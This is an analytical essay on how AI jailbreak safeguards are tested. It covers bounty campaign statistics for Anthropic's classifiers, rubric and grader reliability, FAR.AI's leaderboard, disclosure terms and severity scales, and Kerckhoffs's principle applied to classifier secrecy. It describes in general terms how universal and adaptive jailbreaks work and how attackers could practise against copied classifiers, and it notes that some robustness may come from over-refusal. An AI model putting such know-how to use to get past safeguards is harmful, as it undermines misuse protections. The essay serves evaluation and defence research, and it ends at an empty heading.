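Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so comparing two systems directly is better. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities across the two-classifier design and the exchange classifier, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both had the same true rate, testers would have found about 3.7 of the 15 in the exchange classifier on average. They would have found two or fewer about 25% of the time, a one-sided p-value well above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

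Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for the old design, but their published counts give 2.1. Because so few vulnerabilities were found, the exchange classifier's true vulnerability rate could be anywhere from about a twentieth of the old design's to about twice as high. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.15 when comparing the production system with the old design.

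The new designs may still be better than the old one. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and comparing that total with the old design gives a p-value of about 0.045. This is weak evidence of an improvement, especially since the three were combined after the results were known. An improvement is also plausible because the exchange classifier addresses a known weakness of the old design. But we can't tell from the counts how large any improvement was or which new system is most robust. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed between the old design and the exchange classifier would require about 1.75 million queries for each of the two, which is more than all four campaigns combined.

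The Poisson model probably makes the intervals too narrow. A skilled tester may find several related vulnerabilities, and testers learn as they go, so the events are not independent. The campaigns also differed in several ways:

- The four systems guarded three different Claude models.
- For the two cascades, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000.
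- In these later campaigns, they also gave testers the previous questions and rubrics for practice, and access that did not use up credits.

Some of these changes should have made attacks easier to find. Others could have encouraged people to send more queries, which lowers the rate even if the system is no more robust. Cunningham and colleagues also counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using their access for other purposes. A tester who had learned to avoid the classifiers could fall below that threshold, and more users would fall below it if the system blocked less.

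Cunningham and colleagues also report universal jailbreaks differently across systems. Testers found four attacks that got the old design to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, one that did so with the exchange classifier, and none with the production system. For the cascade without the probe, they report only that no attack matched the detail of an unguarded model, so readers can't tell whether any reached half.

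According to the footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this cascade. A stronger group of attackers could therefore find more than the five vulnerabilities in the table. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for testing various versions, but they don't publish those testers' results or mention whether outside experts broke the production system.

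### How rubric grading works

An attack can get past a classifier and still produce a useless answer, so testers need a way to measure how much harmful information an answer contains. Sharma and colleagues use rubric grading, which has five steps:

1. A helpful-only model answers the question five times.
2. A language model picks out the key phrases in each answer, groups them by topic and combines them into one rubric. A typical answer covers between 8 and 18 topics.
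3. The developer calculates $\alpha$, the average number of rubric topics that the helpful-only answers cover.
4. A grader model puts the attacker's answer into plain English if necessary and counts the topics it covers.
5. In the bounty programme, the answer passes if it covers at least $\alpha/2$ topics, rounded up. In the automated tests it needs $\alpha/4$, rounded up, with a minimum of two, and another model must agree that it answers the original question.

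The example rubric that Sharma and colleagues published has 12 topics, and helpful-only answers cover 9.2 of them on average. An attacker's answer therefore needed to cover five topics to pass in the bounty programme, but would need only three at the automated tests' pass mark.

One submission covered eight topics without naming the dangerous substance, and Sharma and colleagues judged it less useful than an unguarded answer. The grader scored that submission too highly, and errors in that direction make their claim that nobody answered all ten questions more convincing. A grader that misses harmful answers would weaken the claim, because it could hide a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues accept that their method can make both kinds of mistake.

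Sharma and colleagues print the instructions for the grader models, so an outsider could build a similar grading system. Regrading the original attacks would also require the transcripts, the other nine questions and their rubrics. The questions are probably less sensitive than the rubrics, which list details that a useful answer would contain. The paper describes the ten questions as "non-infohazardous", and hundreds of testers had access to them.

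An outsider who wrote ten new questions would get results that are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In the bounty programme, over 30 reports met the half-detail threshold on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. An easier set of questions could therefore make the same classifier look much weaker. Rubrics from a different helpful-only model might also be longer or shorter, which would change the pass mark.

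### How much the grader can change the result

Recent studies of other graders suggest that results depend heavily on which grader is used. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models graded the same 900 answers with the same instructions. The share that they labelled as complying with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

The lowest figure came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that tended to label harmful answers as evasive. On a second set of 900 answers, it labelled none as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time. It could still agree this often because the reference grader had labelled 71.6% of the answers as refusals, which are easy to recognise. Reporting only overall agreement would make this grader look acceptable, even though it missed every successful attack that the reference grader had found.

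When people labelled a sample of 99 answers from the first set, their labels implied a compliance rate of 27.1%, close to the highest rate from any grader, although the grader with the highest rate is not necessarily the most accurate. Even without the three small models that performed worst, the highest rate on the first set was about twice the lowest. Outsiders already have at least one open grader without this problem, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

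Bin Safi's results show that if an outsider replaces an expensive grader with a small open one, the new grader may miss successful attacks. A rebuilt classifier could then wrongly seem as robust as Anthropic's. The results don't show that Anthropic's own graders make the same mistake, because Anthropic grades with Claude models.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six grading methods on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. Five of the methods used the same language model, so their differences come mainly from their procedures. JADES, which splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict, did much worse. On the second set, about a third of the answers it counted as successful attacks were failures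 according to the human labels.

These results support Anthropic's choice of a structured method, although Mu did not test Anthropic's own grader. JADES's developers also created one of the two datasets, which could have given JADES an advantage, but it came first on the other too.

Even a good grader can give misleading results when successful attacks are rare. On the second set, which contains no refusals, JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. Suppose a strong safeguard lets through 1,000 answers, of which only 10 are harmful. A grader with that error rate would add about 39 false successes to the 10 real ones, making the measured success rate nearly five times too high. As a safeguard improves, false successes make up a larger share of the attacks counted as successful, unless people review them.

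Simpler grading can be far less accurate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one type of attack had a 96.0% success rate when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The rate fell to 2.7% when they used a model to check whether the answers were specific and convincing. In many of the answers, the attacked model had misunderstood the task. This type of attack was the most successful of eight by the first method and the least successful by the second.

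### Whether an attack works twice

Even with a perfect grader, the result of an attack partly depends on chance, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Nguyen and colleagues give the standard formula for how repeated attempts add up. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. A reported success rate is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to an older open model 100 times without any jailbreak. Their model grader judged that the model had given a harmful answer at least once to half of the requests.

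A persistent attacker will eventually get a single harmful answer from almost any system by chance, which is another reason to focus on universal jailbreaks. Because chance affects whether an attack works, a failed attempt to repeat one from a bounty report does not show that the report was wrong.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same automated attack more than once against an unprotected open model on 100 harmful requests and compared which requests succeeded each time. The correlation between runs was 0.62, where 1 would mean identical results and 0 no relationship. If two runs each succeed on 74 requests, roughly the success rate they report for the unprotected model, a correlation of 0.62 means that about 15 of the 100 requests have different outcomes even though the overall success rate is the same.

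The choice of attack made a larger difference. A guard model let through 3% of requests under this attack but 19% under another, even though the second used about a thirtieth of the search budget. The 3% figure covers only one attack and would be a poor guide to the guard's general robustness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a probe on random pairs of one ordinary harmful prompt and one harmless prompt. It scored the harmful one higher in 93% of pairs, but it blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had adapted to it. Their probe was much simpler than Anthropic's, so Claude's probes may not fail in the same way. But Cunningham and colleagues based their detailed analysis of probes on about 7,000 existing exchanges in which the attackers had not been adapting to the probe, and their best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. The only published evidence of how Anthropic's probes handle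 people who can adapt to them comes from the production campaign, which found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

### What a checkable report would contain

Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures for any jailbreak result, including the exact grader, its full instructions and how many answers received each label. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a clear definition of success, the same number of attempts for each attack being compared, and graders whose accuracy has been checked. A report on a bounty programme would also need to describe the attackers and the system they faced. Anthropic has already published some of this.

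| Information | Why outsiders need it | Published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system, thresholds and refusal rate | To know which version the result applies to and how much it refused | Main models and refusal rates, but not thresholds |
| Questions | To repeat the test at the same difficulty | One of the ten from the 2025 bounty programme |
| Rubrics and helpful-only answers | To score new attacks on the same scale | One rubric and one partly redacted answer |
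| Pass mark | To know what counts as a universal jailbreak | Yes, but it varies between tests |
| Grader's error rate against human labels | To separate real successes from grading mistakes | No; only the effect of the grader's refusals in the demonstration |
| Number of testers, hours and queries | To judge how hard people tried | All for the demonstration; testers and hours for the 2025 bounty; queries for all four 2026 systems, but hours only for the production system |
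| Results from testers outside the bounty | To avoid relying on one group of attackers | A footnote about the cascade |
| Margins of error | To tell real differences from chance | Not for the 2026 vulnerability rates |
| Attack transcripts | To regrade the original attempts | A few examples |

Anthropic could supply several of the missing items without helping attackers. It could calculate margins of error from the counts it has already published, and a grader's error rate would not help anyone make a weapon or get past a classifier. Thresholds would also be of little use to an attacker without the classifiers' scores. But the rubrics and transcripts contain harmful details and working attacks, so outsiders could check them only if Anthropic gave them access under conditions that kept the material private.

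## Testing a safeguard from outside without its materials

Outsiders can attack Anthropic's deployed models without its rubrics or transcripts. Anyone with an account can send prompts, record which ones get an answer and judge how harmful the answers are. They can also send harmless prompts to see which ones the model refuses. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard gives each model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for refusing benign requests, so readers can see when a model looks safe only because it refuses too much.

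A tester usually can't see which layer stopped an attack. The model may have refused, or a classifier may have blocked the prompt or cut off the answer. The result therefore applies to the whole system. If refusal training alone stopped every attack in a test, the score would be the same whether or not the classifiers worked.

### Who tests, and on what terms

The terms of a test decide how much the public learns from it.

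| Route | Who chooses the questions | Access | Who may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Tester | The product or API that customers use | Tester | Tester |
| CBRN bounty | Developer | By application or invitation, under a non-disclosure agreement | Developer; testers need its consent | Developer |
| Anthropic's cyber reporting channel | Tester, within cybersecurity | The released model | Tester, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Tester; there is no reward |
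| Government institute | Institute | Released models, and unreleased ones if the developer cooperates | Varies | Government |
| Contracted tester | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Developer |

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for CBRN jailbreaks and grade reports against rubrics that testers can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid testers to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. The public therefore hears about a bounty mainly from the company that ran it. It is unclear whether a tester whose attack works on several companies' models may warn the others. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards for developers, so he has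 an interest in a larger role for outside testers.

Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, and can tell other affected companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it drew out instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

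Companies that test AI models under contract can also publish evaluations of their own. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, runs private evaluations for AI developers and in December launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. It says that it pays for the public evaluations itself, controls what it publishes and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes AI models. Nvidia doesn't seem to have received favourable treatment, since iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI processes. The tracker's results also show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a short test may make them look stronger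 than they are.

Government institutes can test systems before release, but the public may never see the results, as with the British and American tests of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer's company, could in principle also see the written rules, thresholds and transcripts, and so could answer many of the questions that a purely outside test leaves open.

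### The UK institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a general procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which dates from before the institute changed its name in February 2025, has five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, and ideally which attackers it has in mind.
2. It lists the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
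3. It gathers evidence, with third parties either producing some of it or assessing it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes down why.

Outside testers mostly come in at the third step, but they depend on the first. If a tester gets a fairly general answer about a dangerous chemical and there is no stated requirement, the tester can't tell whether the safeguard failed or the developer meant to allow the answer. AISI recommends that developers share their final justification with relevant third parties, and sees value in publishing a version, redacted if necessary. AISI followed this with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which gives an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's safeguards are adequate.

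These are recommendations, and the field hasn't settled on a common test. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the most detailed public comparison of safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tried all 1,500 on flagship models from four companies, using the same API that customers use. The questions covered five domains: chemical; biological; radiological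 and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

Running every attack on every question would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight questions in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. They ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 questions in that domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

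FAR.AI also graded answers without a developer's helpful-only model. Timm and colleagues jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and built rubrics from its answers, following the approach of Sharma and colleagues. Automated graders counted an attack as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful content in the rubric. The results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the questions and the reference model were different.

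| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs for the two strongest models come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also gives an estimate of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. All of the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for judging what an attacker would spend. Timm and colleagues also calculated the costs in other ways, which changed the amounts but not the ranking.

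The difference between the models is too large for grading errors to explain. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with none for Fable 5. In biology, the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3 in most other domains.

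Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's classifiers. Davies draws a similar conclusion in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests his team ran with several developers. He credits investment in safeguards more than the models' general intelligence, having found that capability benchmark scores explained under 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

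In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI says that it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the top of its leaderboard, to reduce the risks. This relationship could give FAR.AI a reason to present the two companies favourably. It could also mean that both had already fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI knows how to find. Their scores would then be accurate for this test but overstate how well the safeguards resist attackers with different methods. The second possibility seems more worrying to me as an explanation of a perfect score, and better evidence from unrelated testers would help to rule it out.

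Other rankings differ. *aiXamine* (2026), which tested an older generation of models, placed Grok ahead of Gemini. Claude 4.5 scored 98.5 out of 100 for jailbreak robustness, GPT-5 scored 90.2, Grok 4.1 scored 78.1 and Gemini 3 scored 70.4. The scores depended heavily on the type of attack. Grok 4.1 and Claude 4.5 both scored above 99 on one fixed set of jailbreaks, so someone who ran only that set would have concluded that they were equally robust. On an attack that adapts to the model's answers, Grok's score fell to 38 and Claude's only to 96.

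### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also turned its test into a standard. Under the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a developer should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails the standard lacks protection that other companies already have in production, though Timm and colleagues say that a model that meets it may still be insecure.

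That makes the standard a comparison with competitors, so it will get stricter as they improve. It also rests on Timm and colleagues' argument that developers can meet it using publicly described defences, such as the probes in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The leaderboard doesn't test this claim, because the two companies that did well had their own unpublished data and rules as well as the published methods.

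The standard has no limit on false positives. Timm and colleagues counted jailbreaks but not refusals of harmless requests, and Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a wider safety margin than those on earlier models. Some of Fable 5's robustness may therefore come from blocking legitimate users' requests. Testing it on both jailbreaks and harmless requests, like those on the FORTRESS leaderboard, would show how much.

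### Why zero is only a floor

A thousand failed attacks leave room for many that would work. If 0.3% of the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

Out of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000, though this is approximate because the real sample was spread evenly across the main types of attack. The same reasoning explains why the cost for the two strongest models is a minimum. No attack on them succeeded, so the statistical lower bound depends partly on how many attacks the tester tried, and more failures would raise it even if the models stayed the same.

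The expert's 500 attacks used the same building blocks as the random ones, and Timm and colleagues found that they mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. The test left out attacks that a program refines by repeatedly querying the model. Timm and colleagues say that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but take too many resources to run at this scale.

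Grading errors matter more for a count of zero than for one in the hundreds. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automated graders had counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but had missed 23.6% of real successes. If the graders missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, barely above the 75% pass mark. In biology, where they missed about a third of successes, it would fail. The miss rate can't be that even, since ten attacks passed in biology against Grok 4.3, but some universal jailbreaks probably went uncounted. The labelled answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from earlier Grok, Claude and GPT models. Attacks had rarely succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, so the sample provides little evidence of how often the graders miss successes on them.

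Days later, on 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a recent universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a count of zero, to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard covers a defined set of attacks, so a model can have a count of zero and still be vulnerable to others. Davies reports that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, although doing so had become much harder.

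### The dispute over Fable 5

Finding a bypass doesn't show how serious it is. The US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, after what Barton-Cooper and Gleave call "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". Elsewhere in the same article, they write that the model's cyber capabilities reportedly prompted the suspension. A developer might fix a narrow bypass by retraining a classifier, but a concern about the model's capabilities would apply to any future bypass too.

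Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 3 July, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic then published a detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should block, which is more than it has done for its CBRN classifiers. The list has four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
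| High-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws in code | Allow, apart from some false positives |

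The middle two categories show how people could disagree about the same bypass. Suppose a technique gets Fable 5 to find a software flaw. If other models can find the flaw too, Anthropic's list puts the request in the low-risk category, and the attacker has only got through the safety margin. If no other model can find it, the technique has unlocked a capability the classifiers are meant to protect. Someone who expects the classifiers to stop all such requests would call both cases failures.

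An outsider would need the technique, the model's output and a comparison with other models to decide which case applied in June. The leaderboard can't show which one did, because FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the model's return, when its classifiers may have been different. A narrow bypass also wouldn't have counted in that test, because it wouldn't have worked on 75% of the questions in a domain.

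### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic published a draft severity scale alongside the list. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it was developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. These scores produce a level from 0 to 4, which assessors can then raise but not lower.

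Anthropic illustrates the severity scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A severity score therefore means little without its date, since it can change even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

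In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a similar proposal. Business Standard's *Explained* describes its aim as a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The Jailbreak Rating Framework has four scores from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* sets out:

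| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

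The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

A shared scale would make it easier to compare reports across companies, but outsiders would struggle to check the most important score, capability gain. Deciding whether a jailbreak deserves a 3 requires a comparison with the unguarded model, which developers normally keep internal. A low score depends on which alternatives the assessor considers. For example, an assessor could give a jailbreak of a better-guarded model a lower score because Grok 4.5 has weak cyber safeguards and would give an attacker the same help. That may be a fair estimate of the added risk, but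 one company's poor safeguards would make another company's failures look less serious.

The framework also leaves open who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The two researchers want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. For biological and chemical jailbreaks, the rubric could describe the level of help that counts as severe without listing the harmful details.

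### Legal protection and audit duties

People who test models without an invitation take a legal risk. Trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, even if the tester intends to report the result. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against security researchers who act in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes.

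Developers also have a legal reason not to acknowledge a written report of a dangerous jailbreak, because the report could later help someone who sues them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as one possible explanation for companies' silence, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular case.

Their main proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them, warn every affected company and relevant government body, and let the researcher publish after a limited period. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates fixes between companies, has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to take part.

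Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a more formal route. Companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a developer's framework might contain. It draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter and includes independent external assessors. Such assessors could examine the evidence behind a safeguard as well as attack the finished system, if the developer hands over the materials.

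## Whether publishing defences helps attackers more than defenders

A developer takes less risk by showing its rules and transcripts to a few assessors than by publishing them, because attackers can read whatever is public. Anthropic left details out of its 2025 paper, citing security. The opposing argument, which is much older than AI, is that a safeguard outsiders cannot examine is likely to be weaker than its owner thinks. How far each argument holds depends on the material. Methods and measurements seem safe to publish in most cases, but working attacks and detailed harmful answers mostly do not, and the finished classifier is the hardest case to decide.

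### What an attacker gains from a copy

Each attempt to attack a live service costs money and leaves a record that the developer can see. The developer can suspend the account and use failed attempts as training examples for the next classifier. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can practise on it privately and send only the finished attack to the service.

Practising an attack can take many attempts. One of the automated attacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran used a median of 720 prompts for each harmful request. An account that sent a company 720 versions of one question about chemical weapons would be easy to spot.

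An attacker doesn't need an exact copy of a defence to prepare attacks on it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that attacks prepared on one open guard system sometimes also worked on a different one. They advise developers to train their guard models on private data and to restrict access to those models and closely related ones.

Releasing weights is also permanent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. They doubt that licences help much, and mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. They discuss general-purpose models, but guard models have the same problem. If someone finds a serious flaw a year after release, the developer can fix its own system, but companies still running the old copy stay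 exposed.

There are good replies to these arguments. One is that attackers don't always need much practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed's other attack used a median of only 24 prompts per request, yet it got past the guard model more often than the attack that used 720. Twenty-four messages would attract much less attention. (Both attacks also used probabilities from the guarded model, which a closed service may not reveal, so a real attacker might need more.)

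Secrecy also doesn't make a weak safeguard strong. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models are closed, so the difference must come from something other than secrecy. Keeping a classifier closed probably gives a developer some time and warning, but the warning is only useful if someone at the company reads the logs.

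### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for publishing

The best-known argument against secrecy comes from military codes. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that users can remember the key, the short secret that sets up the cipher, without written notes and can change it at will.

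In the second requirement, Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of equipment such as tables, codebooks and machines. His reason for the requirement was practical. An army that gives a secret codebook to many officers risks losing it in every battle, so the French army mostly restricted coded messages to commanders in chief, although junior officers needed them too. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

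Kerckhoffs also thought that French experts trusted bad ciphers partly because nobody was publishing serious work on breaking them. General Lewal, a former head of the army's staff college, had declared one family of ciphers unreadable. In his article, Kerckhoffs promises a new method for reading the most common ciphers in that family. He also describes a coded dispatch that reached the ministry during the Russo-Turkish War, when the official responsible for codes was away. A staff officer read it without the key in a few hours.

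Published AI defences have a similar record. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, as part of a repeated pattern in which defences that held against a fixed set of attacks failed once attackers adapted to them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's own tests on a weakly protected model, five of seven safeguards made no measurable difference to an adaptive attack, and a sixth lowered its success rate only from 74% to 65%. They note that their test was harder than those in the original papers, so they don't present it as a correction. But a developer that had relied on the original results would have been misled, and others could discover this only because descriptions of the defences were public.

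Openness also helps developers who can't afford to build a safeguard from scratch. Pham and colleagues built their small guard model from an open one, Qwen3Guard. Their model averaged 68.7 F1 on their three main benchmarks, compared with 66.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.1 for GPT-5.2, which are much larger general-purpose models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gives small developers another starting point. Stronger companies also have an interest in small developers' safeguards, because an attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protection.

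But lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle. Anthropic published a paper describing its method in January 2025. Eighteen months later, FAR.AI still found weak safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers could have read the paper and presumably had the money to act on it. Publishing more details would do little to help a company that hasn't used those already available.

The failures of published defences can also be used to argue for or against publication. Outsiders exposed the weaknesses because they had the details of the defences, and an attacker with the same details could have found those weaknesses too. Publication helps defenders only if somebody fixes the weakness, or stops relying on the defence, before an attacker exploits the weakness.

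### What would serve as the key

Kerckhoffs's principle allows one secret, the key. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to an English edition of Kerckhoffs's work, that people often forget the key must be replaceable. Applying the principle to a classifier requires a part that can stay secret, protects the system when everything else is public, and is easy for the developer to change.

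A developer can easily change a classifier's thresholds, but only within a narrow range, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests and a more lenient one lets more attacks through. The developer can also keep the weights secret, but an attacker only needs to find one kind of prompt that the classifier misjudges, and can use each answer or refusal from the service to decide what to try next. With a good cipher, by contrast, a wrong guess at the key reveals only that the guess was wrong.

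Breaking a safeguard also takes far less work than breaking a modern cipher. In the campaign against Anthropic's 2026 production system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Guessing a secret key at random takes about that many attempts if the key is between 18 and 19 bits long. Modern ciphers use keys of at least 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles the work. This comparison is crude, since testers don't guess at random and one success is a poor basis for a rate, but no reasonable correction would close a gap of that size.

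Private training data are the closest thing these defences have to a cryptographic key. If two developers followed the same published method with different data, their classifiers would probably make somewhat different mistakes. This seems to be the idea behind McKenzie and colleagues' advice. It is unclear how different the data must be before an attack on one classifier stops working on the other.

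Retraining can be cheap. The smaller HaloGuard model took eight hours on two H100 GPUs, which would cost about $48 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's classifiers are larger, but computing is unlikely to be their main expense. A classifier retrained on the same data would probably keep many of its old weaknesses. To remove them, the developer needs new examples, and then has to reset the thresholds and test again. Changing a cipher's key, by contrast, makes everything an attacker has learned about the old key useless, and the cipher doesn't need retesting because a good cipher is about equally strong with any key.

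Retraining can also make a classifier worse. When the HaloGuard team relabelled some borderline answers and retrained its guard, the guard missed more harmful answers. Developers have to check for this after every update, and they can't bring in hundreds of human attackers each time.

Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys at will a deceptive advantage, because an army can't count on doing so during a long campaign. He also warned that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. A universal jailbreak similarly keeps working on new questions until the developer changes the safeguard.

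Kerckhoffs's main objection to secrecy is less relevant to AI. An army had to distribute codebooks, which their users could lose, but a developer can keep a classifier on its own servers. His argument applies best to design and testing. Developers should assume that attackers know how a safeguard works, and should test it against people who do. Anthropic did this in its first bounty programme by telling its paid testers the safeguard's architecture. A developer can follow this rule without publishing any weights.

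### When disclosure favours the defender

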